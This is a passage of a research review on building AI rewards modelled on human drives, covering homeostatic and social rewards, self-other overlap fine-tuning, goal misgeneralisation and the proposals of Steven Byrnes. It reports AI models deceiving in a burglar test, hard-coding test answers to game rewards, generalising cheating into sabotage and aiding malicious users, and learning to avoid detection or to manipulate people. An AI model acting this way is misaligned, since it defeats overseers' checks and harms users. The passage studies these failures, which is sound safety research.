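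The single network did well only after a long initial period of random moves, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's choices help the others explore. When the agent goes to one corner for water, the food module gets data about places it would not have steered the agent to. A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also performed well as the number of needs grew.

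The result most relevant to safety came from a simulated fault. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels near their set points, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

It is tempting to conclude that separate drives make an agent robust, but the reward formula may explain much of the difference. The combined drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. The stuck level was 15 above its set point, so if the agent reduced another deviation from 2 to 1, with the remaining two at zero, it earned only

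√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

The module for that need would have earned 2² − 1² = 3 for the same improvement. The fault therefore made the single network's reward for meeting its other needs about 90 times smaller. A single network whose drive was the plain sum of the squared deviations wouldn't have this problem, and testing one would show how much separating the needs into modules contributes by itself.

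In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained simulated agents with a homeostatic reward to study how much behaviour can come from homeostasis alone. The agents changed their behaviour according to their internal state. Of the several versions of the reward the researchers compared, the one that rewarded reductions in the drive worked best. The section on innate drives showed that this reward and a suitably scaled penalty on the drive itself favour the same best policy, so the advantage may lie in how easily agents learn from each version.

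A simpler reward may not be enough to produce homeostatic behaviour. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an earlier study in which a reward just for capturing food did not produce it. In *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation* (2018), agents with both a curiosity reward and a homeostatic drive explored better than agents with curiosity alone.

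These studies measured how well agents met their needs, explored, or coped with change. The agents had no chance to harm anyone, so the results show that engineers can make such drives work, but not that the drives make an agent safer.

### Does a bounded goal stay bounded?

The hope in the paperclip example was that an agent with a homeostatic drive would stop once it had enough. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, built a set of small simulated worlds to test this. In the simplest homeostatic one, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid needs food and receives a penalty for having either too little or too much. Learning agents trained for about a million steps before Pihlakas tested them on new layouts. He compared them with an agent that moved at random and with a short handwritten program. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, but only once on each task. The average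 scores were:

| | Random moves | DQN (one version) | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a limit | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, with limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

Both the DQN and the language model were excellent at collecting unlimited food, but neither did better than random moves once the need had a limit. Their scores in the limited case look more like starvation than the greed Pihlakas designed the tests to catch. An agent that moves at random occasionally finds food, so one that never ate should score slightly worse, as the language model did. The language model's score with two needs was also exactly twice its score with one, as we would expect if it met neither.

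If so, we can learn little about runaway behaviour from the experiment, but it does show that an agent may fail to learn a bounded objective even when the objective is written correctly. The DQN in Dulberg and colleagues' experiment did learn one, but its map never changed and it was rewarded for every small improvement. When Pihlakas kept the layout fixed, DQN's score improved to −72.91, still far below that of the handwritten rules. He also mentions DQN experiments in which the agent did very well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, so a good average wouldn't be very reassuring either.

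In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models the control problem without a map. In one task, a level starts near a target of 100 and changes at random by between −5 and +3 at each step. The model replies with a number, which the program adds to the level. The model earns one point for each unit it adds, but if the level is more than 10 away from the target, it loses ten points for each unit of that distance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, with 100 steps per run, and showed them the whole history at every step.

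Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often managed for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 75 units to one level, then 80, then 85, and continued in this way until it added 325 at step 99. By then the level was 10,984 above its target. That addition earned the model 325 points, but it also received a penalty of nearly 110,000.

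Another task had no upper target, but each additional unit of a resource was worth less than the one before. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided ten units between two resources at each step. It went from an even split to nine and one by shifting one unit at a time, then put all ten units into the first resource for the rest of the run. At the end, ten more units of that resource earned 0.9 points, while ten units of the other would have earned 6.3. An explicit instruction to balance the two improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

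Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures resemble a runaway optimiser's, but they give several possible causes. One is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent answers, and this explanation seems to fit the numbers best. The program set no upper limit on how much a model could add to a level, so a system maximising the amount would have had no reason to go up in fives, whereas a system predicting the next item in a sequence might well continue 75, 80, 85 with 90. Copying could still do harm if the numbers controlled a real reservoir, but it would need a different remedy from maximising.

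It's unclear how common the failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected examples from the logs and did not report overall rates. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also described the goals in a prompt and did not train the models on the homeostatic rewards. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that a language model will keep to a limit just because a prompt states it, but they don't show what would happen if the limit were part of the model's training objective.

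### Rewards that depend on others

Homeostatic drives concern only the agent's own condition. In 2018, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues gave agents a reward that also depended on fairness. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain people's choices in bargaining and similar experiments. The formula therefore has some basis in human behaviour, but nobody inferred it from the brain. In simplified form, an agent's reward is

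own income − α × (others' average lead over it) − β × (its average lead over others)

where a negative lead counts as zero. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Suppose that both are 0.5, and that one of five agents has recently collected 10 apples while the others have collected 2 each. The first agent leads by 8 on average, so its reward falls from 10 to 6. Each of the others is behind one agent by 8 and level with three, an average of 2, so its reward falls from 2 to 1.

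The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and clearing it earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks too many will run out. In both games, agents can fine each other. Ordinary learning agents did badly because each one gained by leaving the others to clean the river or limit their picking.

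Guilt helped in Cleanup because an agent that earned more than the others by relying on their cleaning lost reward, which made cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, because envious agents fined those that took too many apples. One envious agent among five was enough to improve the group's result.

This result complicates the idea of editing human motivation before copying it. An engineer choosing among human drives would probably keep guilt and delete envy, but envy was the more useful of the two in Harvest. Envy might still do great damage in a game without a shared resource to protect. This suggests that the effect of a social drive depends on the situation and on which other agents are present, and that engineers can't judge it from the drive's name.

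In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues tried a different social reward in the same two games. Their agents received extra reward for influencing what others did. To calculate it, an agent compares how a neighbour is likely to act, given the agent's actual move, with how the neighbour would act on average across all the moves the agent could have made. If the neighbour would go left or right with equal probability on average, but goes right 90% of the time after the agent's actual move, the influence (measured by KL divergence) is

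0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the neighbour ignores the agent's move, the influence is zero.

Groups of agents with this reward collected more apples than groups of ordinary agents. In one case, an agent learned to move only when it was going after apples, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that there were apples outside the neighbour's field of view. In another version, each agent learned its own model of how the others behave and used it to estimate its influence on them. This version was more realistic than Hughes and colleagues' set-up, in which agents received the others' rewards as an input.

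The idea came from human social learning, but the formula wasn't based on measurements of people. The formula also rewards every kind of influence equally. A useful hint and a threat that each raised the chance of going right to 90% would earn the same 0.37. The hints were useful in these games because agents had good reason to ignore signals that didn't help them. A more capable agent might find it easier to influence people by deceiving them, and this reward would encourage the deception.

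Rewards for fairness have a related weakness. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. He argues that an agent trained this way can learn to avoid getting caught, because a penalty for stealing is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. An agent in Cleanup that collected apples undetected would receive no guilt penalty. Byrnes thinks human social drives avoid part of this problem because they respond to a person's thoughts, so people can feel ashamed of something that nobody else will ever discover.

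### Representing others like oneself

In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues introduced self-other overlap fine-tuning, a method meant to change how a language model represents other people. They were partly inspired by brain scans of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. In these donors, an area called the anterior insula responded to a stranger's pain in much the same way as to their own. The training itself used no brain data.

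The researchers write pairs of sentences that are alike except that one is about the model and the other is about someone else. They run both through the model, record its internal activity at a chosen point, and use the difference between the two recordings as a loss. Training then adjusts the model to reduce this difference.

To test the effect of fine-tuning, the researchers told each model that it had a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another, and that a burglar called Bob wanted the expensive one. Bob then asked where it was. An answer counted as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. Fine-tuning reduced the proportion of deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. General ability fell slightly or not at all.

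These are big effects for such a simple loss, but the test has problems. The most obvious is that many people think it's right to mislead a burglar, so a model that tells him where its owner's valuables are isn't clearly safer. A low score could reflect either honesty or indifference to what happens next.

The model might also give the true answer for the wrong reason. If fine-tuning makes the model treat Bob somewhat like itself, "Where should Bob go?" becomes more like "Where should I go?", and the model would choose the room with the expensive object. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still distinguish Bob's knowledge from their own, which rules out the crudest form of this confusion. A better test would be for Bob to ask where the cheap object is, because a model answering for itself would still name the room with the expensive object instead of directing him to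 the cheap one.

The overlap also might not last. The learner in the earlier toothache example lost its empathy once experience taught it to tell a friend's pain from its own. Self-other overlap fine-tuning uses an added loss to make a model's representations of itself and others more similar, but later training on a task where the distinction helped could separate them again. Byrnes's proposed circuit avoids this by switching off learning at the right moments. An engineer might have to keep the overlap loss on throughout training, then check that the model hadn't learned to represent the distinction somewhere the loss doesn't measure.

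### Borrowing representations

Researchers have used brain recordings most directly to change how networks represent images. Mineault and colleagues treat this as a separate proposal from inferring the brain's loss functions, which is supposed to help with specification, meaning that a system does what its designers intended. They expect brain data to help mainly with robustness, meaning sensible behaviour on unexpected inputs, and also with specification if the data are used for fine-tuning. A car can have robust vision without good specification, for example if its network is very good at recognising a stop sign through fog but its controller has a terrible objective.

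In 2020, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of standard vision networks with a simulation of V1, the first cortical area for vision. The simulation used fixed filters that respond to edges, with sizes and orientations drawn from published measurements of monkey neurons, and added random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. They then trained the rest of each network on labelled images as usual.

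The accuracy of one widely used network under adversarial attack rose from roughly 16% to 51%. Its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or snow, and fell from about 76% to 72% on clean images. When the researchers removed the noise, much of the protection against attacks disappeared. Neurons in V1 really are noisy, but many kinds of noise can make a network harder to attack, so not all of the improvement is evidence that copying a monkey's filters helps.

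Other groups trained networks on neural recordings directly. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues showed images to mice and measured how similarly the neurons in visual cortex responded to each pair of images. They then trained a network to classify images with a combined loss of roughly this form:

classification error + λ × (similarity in the network − similarity in the mouse)²

If the mouse responded to two images with a similarity of 0.8 and the network with 0.3, that pair added 0.25λ to the loss. The resulting network was more robust to noise and adversarial attacks than one trained only to classify. Dapello and colleagues later trained networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, which also improved robustness and made the networks' mistakes more like people's.

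Brain data can improve an artificial system, but the reason may be fairly mundane. In 2023, Li and colleagues investigated why their mouse-trained network was robust and found that it relied more on coarse image features and less on fine detail. Robust networks that had never been trained on brain data relied on coarse features in the same way. Blurring images before giving them to a network also provided some protection. Engineers may therefore be able to get part of the benefit without brain data, although the mouse recordings led the researchers to this finding.

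Chong Guo and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2022. They designed adversarial images for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys and found that the neurons were about as sensitive to them as units in networks trained to resist such attacks. Since monkeys recognise objects very reliably, their robustness may depend on how the brain combines the responses of many neurons, and a network that copies individual responses could fail to gain that robustness.

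These researchers could measure robustness precisely, run ordinary networks as controls and repeat the experiment thousands of times, but it still took several years to find that a simple property explained part of the effect. If an AI with a human-like social reward behaved better than one without it, researchers would need similar controls, including agents with equally complicated rewards unrelated to humans.

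### The closest attempts

The experiment closest to the full plan measured people's pulse instead of their brain activity. In 2019, Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded the pulse of people driving in a simulator. When the body prepares for danger, less blood flows to the fingers, which a sensor can detect. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict this change from what the driver saw, then used its predictions as an extra reward for an artificial agent learning to drive. The agent learned faster and had fewer collisions during training than one without the extra reward.

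This experiment has the right overall structure, because the researchers learned a reward function from people's bodily responses, moved it to a very different kind of learner and measured something related to safety. But the reward concerned danger to the driver, which is a much simpler matter than concern for a pedestrian. It also isn't clear how much the human data mattered. The extra reward gave the agent a signal before a collision instead of after it, and an engineer could produce a similar signal with a formula based on speed and distance to the nearest obstacle.

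Some researchers have taken rewards directly from the brain without recovering the function that produces them. In 2015, Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues had people watch a device move while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The brain responds in a characteristic way when it registers a mistake, and a reinforcement learning program used these responses as feedback to learn which movements led to the person's intended target. The program did not have access to the rule behind the responses, so it could not evaluate a new situation without a person watching.

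The simulated learner that used dopamine signals from mice as its reward has the same limitation, and researchers tested only how closely it resembled the mice, not how safe it was.

A first complete test could use thirst, because its physiology is well understood. Researchers could measure how the reward for water changes with an animal's need, fit a formula to it, and use that formula as the reward for artificial agents that share a limited supply with others. They could then compare these agents with agents that have an ordinary reward for water and agents that copy the animal's drinking, to see which leave enough for the others. The agents would also need to face shortages and layouts that the animal never experienced, since a copied reward is supposed to be most useful in new conditions.

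## Would an AI trained on human-like rewards acquire human-like values?

If researchers inferred the reward that makes people care about their friends, and engineers built it into an AI, the AI would still have to learn its values from that reward, as a child does. It might learn to pursue a goal that was only correlated with the reward during training (goal misgeneralisation), or it might get the reward in ways the engineers never intended (reward hacking).

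### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, and the coin was at the far right in every one.

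The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same behaviour in training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and shows that it can cause goal misgeneralisation in any task. Researchers face much the same problem when they infer a reward from behaviour, except that here the machine has to infer the goal.

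The agent's value function and its behaviour reflected different wrong goals. The value function gave the end of a level a high value whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

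More varied training helps a lot. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

Training can also give more weight to rare levels. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right gets 0 there instead of 10, but its average reward falls by only 0.01, and training that stops slightly short of the maximum may never correct this. The agent's regret in that level, the gap between its reward and the best possible one, is 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that approximately maximises average reward, but not after training that minimises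 the worst expected regret. Existing methods based on regret were more robust in simple grid worlds, though they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

Both remedies require training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Such situations are easy to arrange when the goal is to reach a coin. For a social reward, the important distinction might be between caring about people and caring about them only while they can switch the machine off, and engineers can't safely give a machine power over everyone to find out which it has learned. In a more encouraging experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent reportedly learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, without further information about rewards. But it still needed experience of those levels, and a powerful machine might do serious harm while gaining experience of new situations.

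### What comes first

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, such as a red cross. Some agents had a single goal, while others had one goal for 3 million steps and then a second for 3 million more. The researchers then offered 108 agents choices between two objects, using 276 different pairs. By giving each object a score, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. So the agents had fairly coherent preferences about objects they had never had to choose between before.

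Goals from the first stage persisted through the second and affected what the agents learned there. A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agent values an object by adding a number for its colour to a number for its shape, and training raises both numbers equally until the total for the goal is 10. An agent whose first goal is a red ring ends up with 5 for red and 5 for ring. If its next goal is a red cross, the red cross already totals 5, so red rises to 7.5 and cross only to 2.5. If its first goal had been a black ring, red and cross would both have reached 5. In both cases ring keeps its 5, although the agent is no longer rewarded for rings.

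These were small networks in simple mazes, but the same thing could happen to a social reward that engineers add late in training. If the machine already values finishing tasks, and finishing tasks usually pleases people, it may have little left to learn from their pleasure. This is a reason to copy the timing of the brain's rewards as well as the rewards themselves.

The outcome can also depend on quirks of the network. Most of Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was a mistake under the training reward, because the reward had never covered this case.

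### The analogy with evolution

People who worry about goal misgeneralisation often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, yet most people care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have, and many use contraception. Langosco and colleagues use this example to argue that a difficult goal in a complex world has many proxies, which are often simpler to learn or give more frequent feedback.

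Quintin Pope criticized the analogy to evolution in 2023. He argued that evolution selected genomes that build reward circuits, and that each person then learns from those rewards over a lifetime, so evolution never trained anyone to want descendants. On this view, the relevant comparison for AI is between people's innate rewards and the values they learn from them. Jacob Cannell argued the same year that evolution succeeded in terms of reproductive fitness, since there are about eight billion humans.

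Pope's objection seems right about copying innate rewards, because nobody proposes to train an AI on its number of descendants. Cannell's is weaker, since birth rates in many rich countries have fallen below the level needed to keep the population steady. But Pope's comparison doesn't remove the problem either, because people's learned values can override what they would find rewarding. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function.

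Most of us would call this good judgement, but an engineer who had designed the reward would see an agent refusing to pursue it and tampering with it. If an AI did the same with a reward for human welfare, we might like the result much less.

### When the reward is wrong

In reward hacking, the reward function gives a high score to behaviour that the designer didn't want. Suppose a model has to write a program that multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the only test is that the answer for n = 5 must be 120. A program that returns 120 for every n will pass. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a small language model on solutions that hard-coded the expected answers like this, and the model learned to do the same.

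This fault can spread to other behavior. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Similarly, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models' scores on tests of misalignment rose clearly when they began to hack their rewards, but not in training runs where they never learned to.

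The wider misbehaviour depends on what the model is told about cheating. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable (a technique called inoculation prompting), the models in *Shallow Beliefs* still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never hacked. The researchers also trained a model on invented documents until it consistently expressed the belief that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. It kept expressing this belief under adversarial questioning and in debate, but the belief didn't prevent it from becoming misaligned.

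Two models can therefore receive the same reward for the same cheating and end up with different dispositions. If this result generalises, engineers who want to choose an AI's values would have to control how it interprets the behaviour being rewarded, as well as choose its reward function. Similarly, a child who wins at cards by bluffing learns a different lesson from one who wins by cheating.

### Would limits or several rewards help?

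Humans have many kinds of rewards, which tend to weaken as they get more of each. Both features make some reward hacks less attractive.

Suppose a machine has one reward for useful work and another for good company, and honest effort earns 8 from each, for a total of 16. Tampering with the first reward would earn it 1,000 but leave no time to earn the second, so tampering wins. If each reward is capped at 10, tampering earns only 10 and honest effort wins. But if tampering takes hardly any time, the machine can tamper with one reward and earn the other honestly, for a total of 18, so even with the cap it still gains a little by tampering.

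An agent with a limited goal can also have reasons to keep working after it has probably met the goal. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for having 100 paperclips, and it is 99% sure that it has counted them correctly. Its expected reward is 9.9, and making a few thousand spares might raise this to 9.99. A small penalty for effort, such as 0.1, would stop it in this case.

A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, suggests using diminishing returns to make AIs cautious. Suppose $500 gives an AI 90% of the satisfaction it could ever have. A guaranteed $500 is then worth 0.9, while a 50% chance of taking over the world is worth 0.5, so the AI would rather work for the money.

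Byrnes replies that the same caution would make the AI tell people what they want to hear. If people pay for advice they like, pleasing advice is worth 0.9 to the AI. Honest advice that they have only a 40% chance of accepting is worth 0.36, which is less than rebellion. The commenter proposes paying the AI later, once people know whether the advice was good. That could work for many kinds of advice, but Byrnes means advice on preventing a catastrophe. If that advice turned out to be bad, nobody would be left to withhold the money.

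### Sympathy without limits

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes examines what might happen if engineers gave a powerful AI the two social rewards he considers most useful: Sympathy Reward, for other people's happiness, and Approval Reward, for their good opinion.

A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward could maximize that reward simply by strapping everyone down and putting them on a heroin drip. Few kind people would do this even if they could. Byrnes attributes this restraint to Approval Reward, which in his theory leads people to take pride in their character, follow norms and respect what others want.

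The machine would therefore need a balance between the two. Byrnes argues that one should exist, because an extremely strong Sympathy Reward leads to forced bliss and an extremely weak one does nothing, so some strength in between should do some good without overwhelming everything else. He concedes that this isn't airtight, and a small example shows how it can fail:

| | Sympathy | Pride minus effort |
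|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 10 | −0.1 |
| Forced bliss | 1,000 | −20 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the machine multiplies sympathy by a weight w, adds the other column and picks the highest total. It prefers ordinary help to doing nothing if w is above 0.01, and to forced bliss if w is below about 0.02, so the designers have to set w within a narrow range. If the machine later finds a way to produce ten times as much bliss, the upper limit falls to about 0.002, and no value of w meets both conditions. A weight that worked when the machine was weak could therefore fail as it became more powerful, unless pride worked as a veto that no amount of bliss could outweigh.

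The machine might also get around a veto by changing society's norms. If it wanted both to follow the norms and to make everyone blissful, it could shift them a little at a time until people approved of the drip. Byrnes thinks a farsighted machine with the right kind of pride would notice that it was manipulating people and disapprove of itself. He considers failure through gradual manipulation possible but not inevitable.

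### Who counts?

Sympathy for the wrong things could be nearly as harmful as no sympathy. An AI that failed to recognise people as worth caring about might treat them the way we treat bacteria, and one that cared about teddy bears might give them resources that people needed.

Engineers have an advantage over evolution here, because they can already build good detectors for human faces and speech. Byrnes would tune the AI to care about people specifically, so animals would benefit only through people's concern for them. He says that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. That offers little reassurance about farm animals, because treating them better would require some sacrifice.

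Better detectors alone wouldn't give an AI a human-like moral circle, which also depends on experience and motivation. Someone may start to care about bees after reading an essay or because their friends do. A machine with Sympathy Reward would encounter far more suffering than any one person does, so it would have a constant incentive to look away or to stop seeing some of the sufferers as people.

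### Honesty without the risk of getting caught

Byrnes wavered for a long time on whether human decency depends on people having roughly equal power. He says when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. Suppose a lie gains someone 1 unit and the shame of being caught takes away 100. If nothing else matters to them, they will be honest only when the chance of being caught is above 1%. A superintelligent machine might reduce its own chance of being caught to one in a million.

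Pride could change this. If lying also takes away 2 in self-respect whether or not anyone finds out, it is never worth it. Byrnes points out that some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they are trying to manipulate. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble despite having enormous power in Singapore for 30 years. Lee is a debatable example, because his government detained political opponents without trial. Byrnes concludes that virtues can survive extreme inequalities of power, but only "in a certain kind of setup".

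It is also unclear how long a machine's pride would last. In Byrnes's theory, learned reactions to good and bad behaviour develop from real experiences such as approval and shame. If those reactions keep updating, a machine that lies without being caught may learn that lying is fine. If engineers stop the updates, the reactions will reflect an outdated picture of the world and may lose their meaning as the machine makes new discoveries. Byrnes finds both options unappealing but leans towards continued updating, because people already live with that problem.

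### A different body and childhood

Human social drives have only ever operated in human bodies, in human cultures and at human speed. Each of these may matter.

In Byrnes's proposed circuit, a person's bodily arousal affects how much another person's feelings matter to them. A machine has no such arousal, so engineers would have to provide a substitute. They could give it something like human emotions of its own, or let it learn about human emotions from videos and then find those concepts inside its network. Byrnes leans towards the second. He thinks either would be easier with a complete model of human emotions, which doesn't exist.

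Videos could train sympathy but not the wish for approval, because nobody in a video reacts to the viewer. To learn that wish, the machine would have to talk to real people who sometimes praise it. A child gets this kind of feedback for years from adults who are stronger, know more and can see through most of its lies. A capable machine might never go through such a period. Byrnes also suspects that a machine would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

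This problem gets worse if the machine thinks faster than people. At 100 times human speed, it goes through 20 years of its own time in 73 days and gets only 73 days' worth of human reactions. A quick reply from a person takes several minutes of the machine's time. Engineers could slow the machine down during its upbringing, but the upbringing would then take longer.

### Keeping the good drives and dropping the bad

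Spite looks like the easiest drive to leave out, because an engineer could keep the friend-or-enemy setting in Byrnes's circuit always positive. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims would be reason enough for such a machine to stand up to bullies. But if people read others' emotions through their own, as he proposes, a machine without spite might be worse at recognising spite in others. He suggests that engineers might need to include a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

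Status-seeking is harder to remove. Byrnes would like to leave it out too, but he argues that Approval Reward produces it, along with pride and norm-following. Turning down Approval Reward to make an AI seek status less would also make it less inclined to follow norms. If he is right, researchers may not be able to list human motives and keep only the nice ones.

Byrnes proposes influencing what the machine takes pride in. One way is to choose whom it admires, but a machine that wants someone's approval may learn to flatter or deceive them. He prefers to start from a different innate drive. Someone who loves wine is likely to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, a machine that hated confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. He imagines the result as a disagreeable nerd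 who insists on telling people the truth.

This is an ingenious idea, but the evidence for it is mostly Byrnes's account of his own personality. A love of understanding doesn't reliably make people honest, since some scientists commit fraud. Byrnes compares the mechanism to a Rube Goldberg machine. He says he hates the overall plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse.

### Is it worth trying?

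Byrnes wants a new field of "reward function design". Researchers have worked extensively on how agents can maximise a reward, but very little on which rewards would make a powerful agent kind. He treats human social instincts as proof that such rewards exist. Differences between an AI's circumstances and ours weaken that proof, including differences in power, body and upbringing.

Marblestone supports the research but is more cautious about what it could achieve. He writes in Asterisk that the aim should be to imitate how the brain teaches itself, not to copy the brain exactly. He warns against overselling the research as a near-term route to safe AI, and accepts that even if we understood perfectly how the brain steers itself, we might not know how to steer a superintelligence.

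In 2025, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. He reasoned that a baby has a great deal of control over its mother, even though she is more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks that Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme. But a good mother often overrules her baby, so an AI that cared for us in this way might keep us safe and comfortable without letting us decide very much.

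Some critics think that no reward function, however well designed, would stay safe under strong optimisation, because a capable enough agent will find whatever extreme outcome scores highest. They would rely on a reward function only alongside other measures, such as careful pretraining, limits on what the AI can do and tools for inspecting its thoughts. Byrnes agrees with much of this. He argues that the more closely a learner's desires fit its reward function, the more it will exploit the function's mistakes, and he has no neat solution. He still hopes mainly for rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking.

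Others object that the stakes are too high. Byrnes sees trusting an AI with human-like drives as similar to how people have always handed the future to a new generation without knowing what it would choose. But later generations could usually correct the mistakes of earlier ones. If a single AI controlled the future and had slightly wrong values, perhaps nobody could correct its mistakes.

### What if AI doesn't resemble the brain?

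All this assumes that advanced AI will be a reinforcement learner that works much like the brain. Byrnes expects this because he doubts that language models will reach general intelligence. He points out that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while engineers have spent many years and billions of dollars on self-driving cars. Critics reply that a new driver has already spent years seeing and moving, and practises on roads designed for humans. Language-model agents have made rapid progress on long programming and research tasks, so as of late 2026 the case that AI needs a brain-like design looks weaker than it did a few years ago.

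Marblestone may concede too much when he writes in Asterisk that, if large language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety". Language models first learn to predict text, but engineers then train them on rewards from human ratings or from tasks with checkable answers. The experiments in which cheating led to wider misbehaviour used language models. Byrnes also says in *Reward Function Design* that his argument about rewards that teach an AI not to get caught applies equally to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

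Other parts of the theory matter less for language models. Thought Assessors, for example, would connect innate rewards to concepts that a brain has yet to learn, but a language model has already learned a lot about friendship before it receives its first reward. Some researchers therefore expect it to learn human values from text too, and expect later training only to select among the many characters it can already imitate. The inoculation results seem to fit this view, because cheating is evidence of an obedient character when the instructions allow it and of a dishonest one when they forbid it.

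But a model can understand kindness without being kind, and text contains a lot of cruelty it could imitate. As engineers add more reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour will depend more on what they reward. Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest that early values can persist through later training, so values learned from text could last, but nobody knows whether this holds for a large model after years' worth of practice at winning.

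Engineers could test one of Byrnes's ideas on language models without waiting for a brain-like AI. They could find a model's internal representation of a user's distress and use it to add a reward for relieving that distress. The model might learn to help, or it might learn to stop representing distress where the engineers measure it. As a control, they could train a second model whose added reward is based only on how users say they feel.
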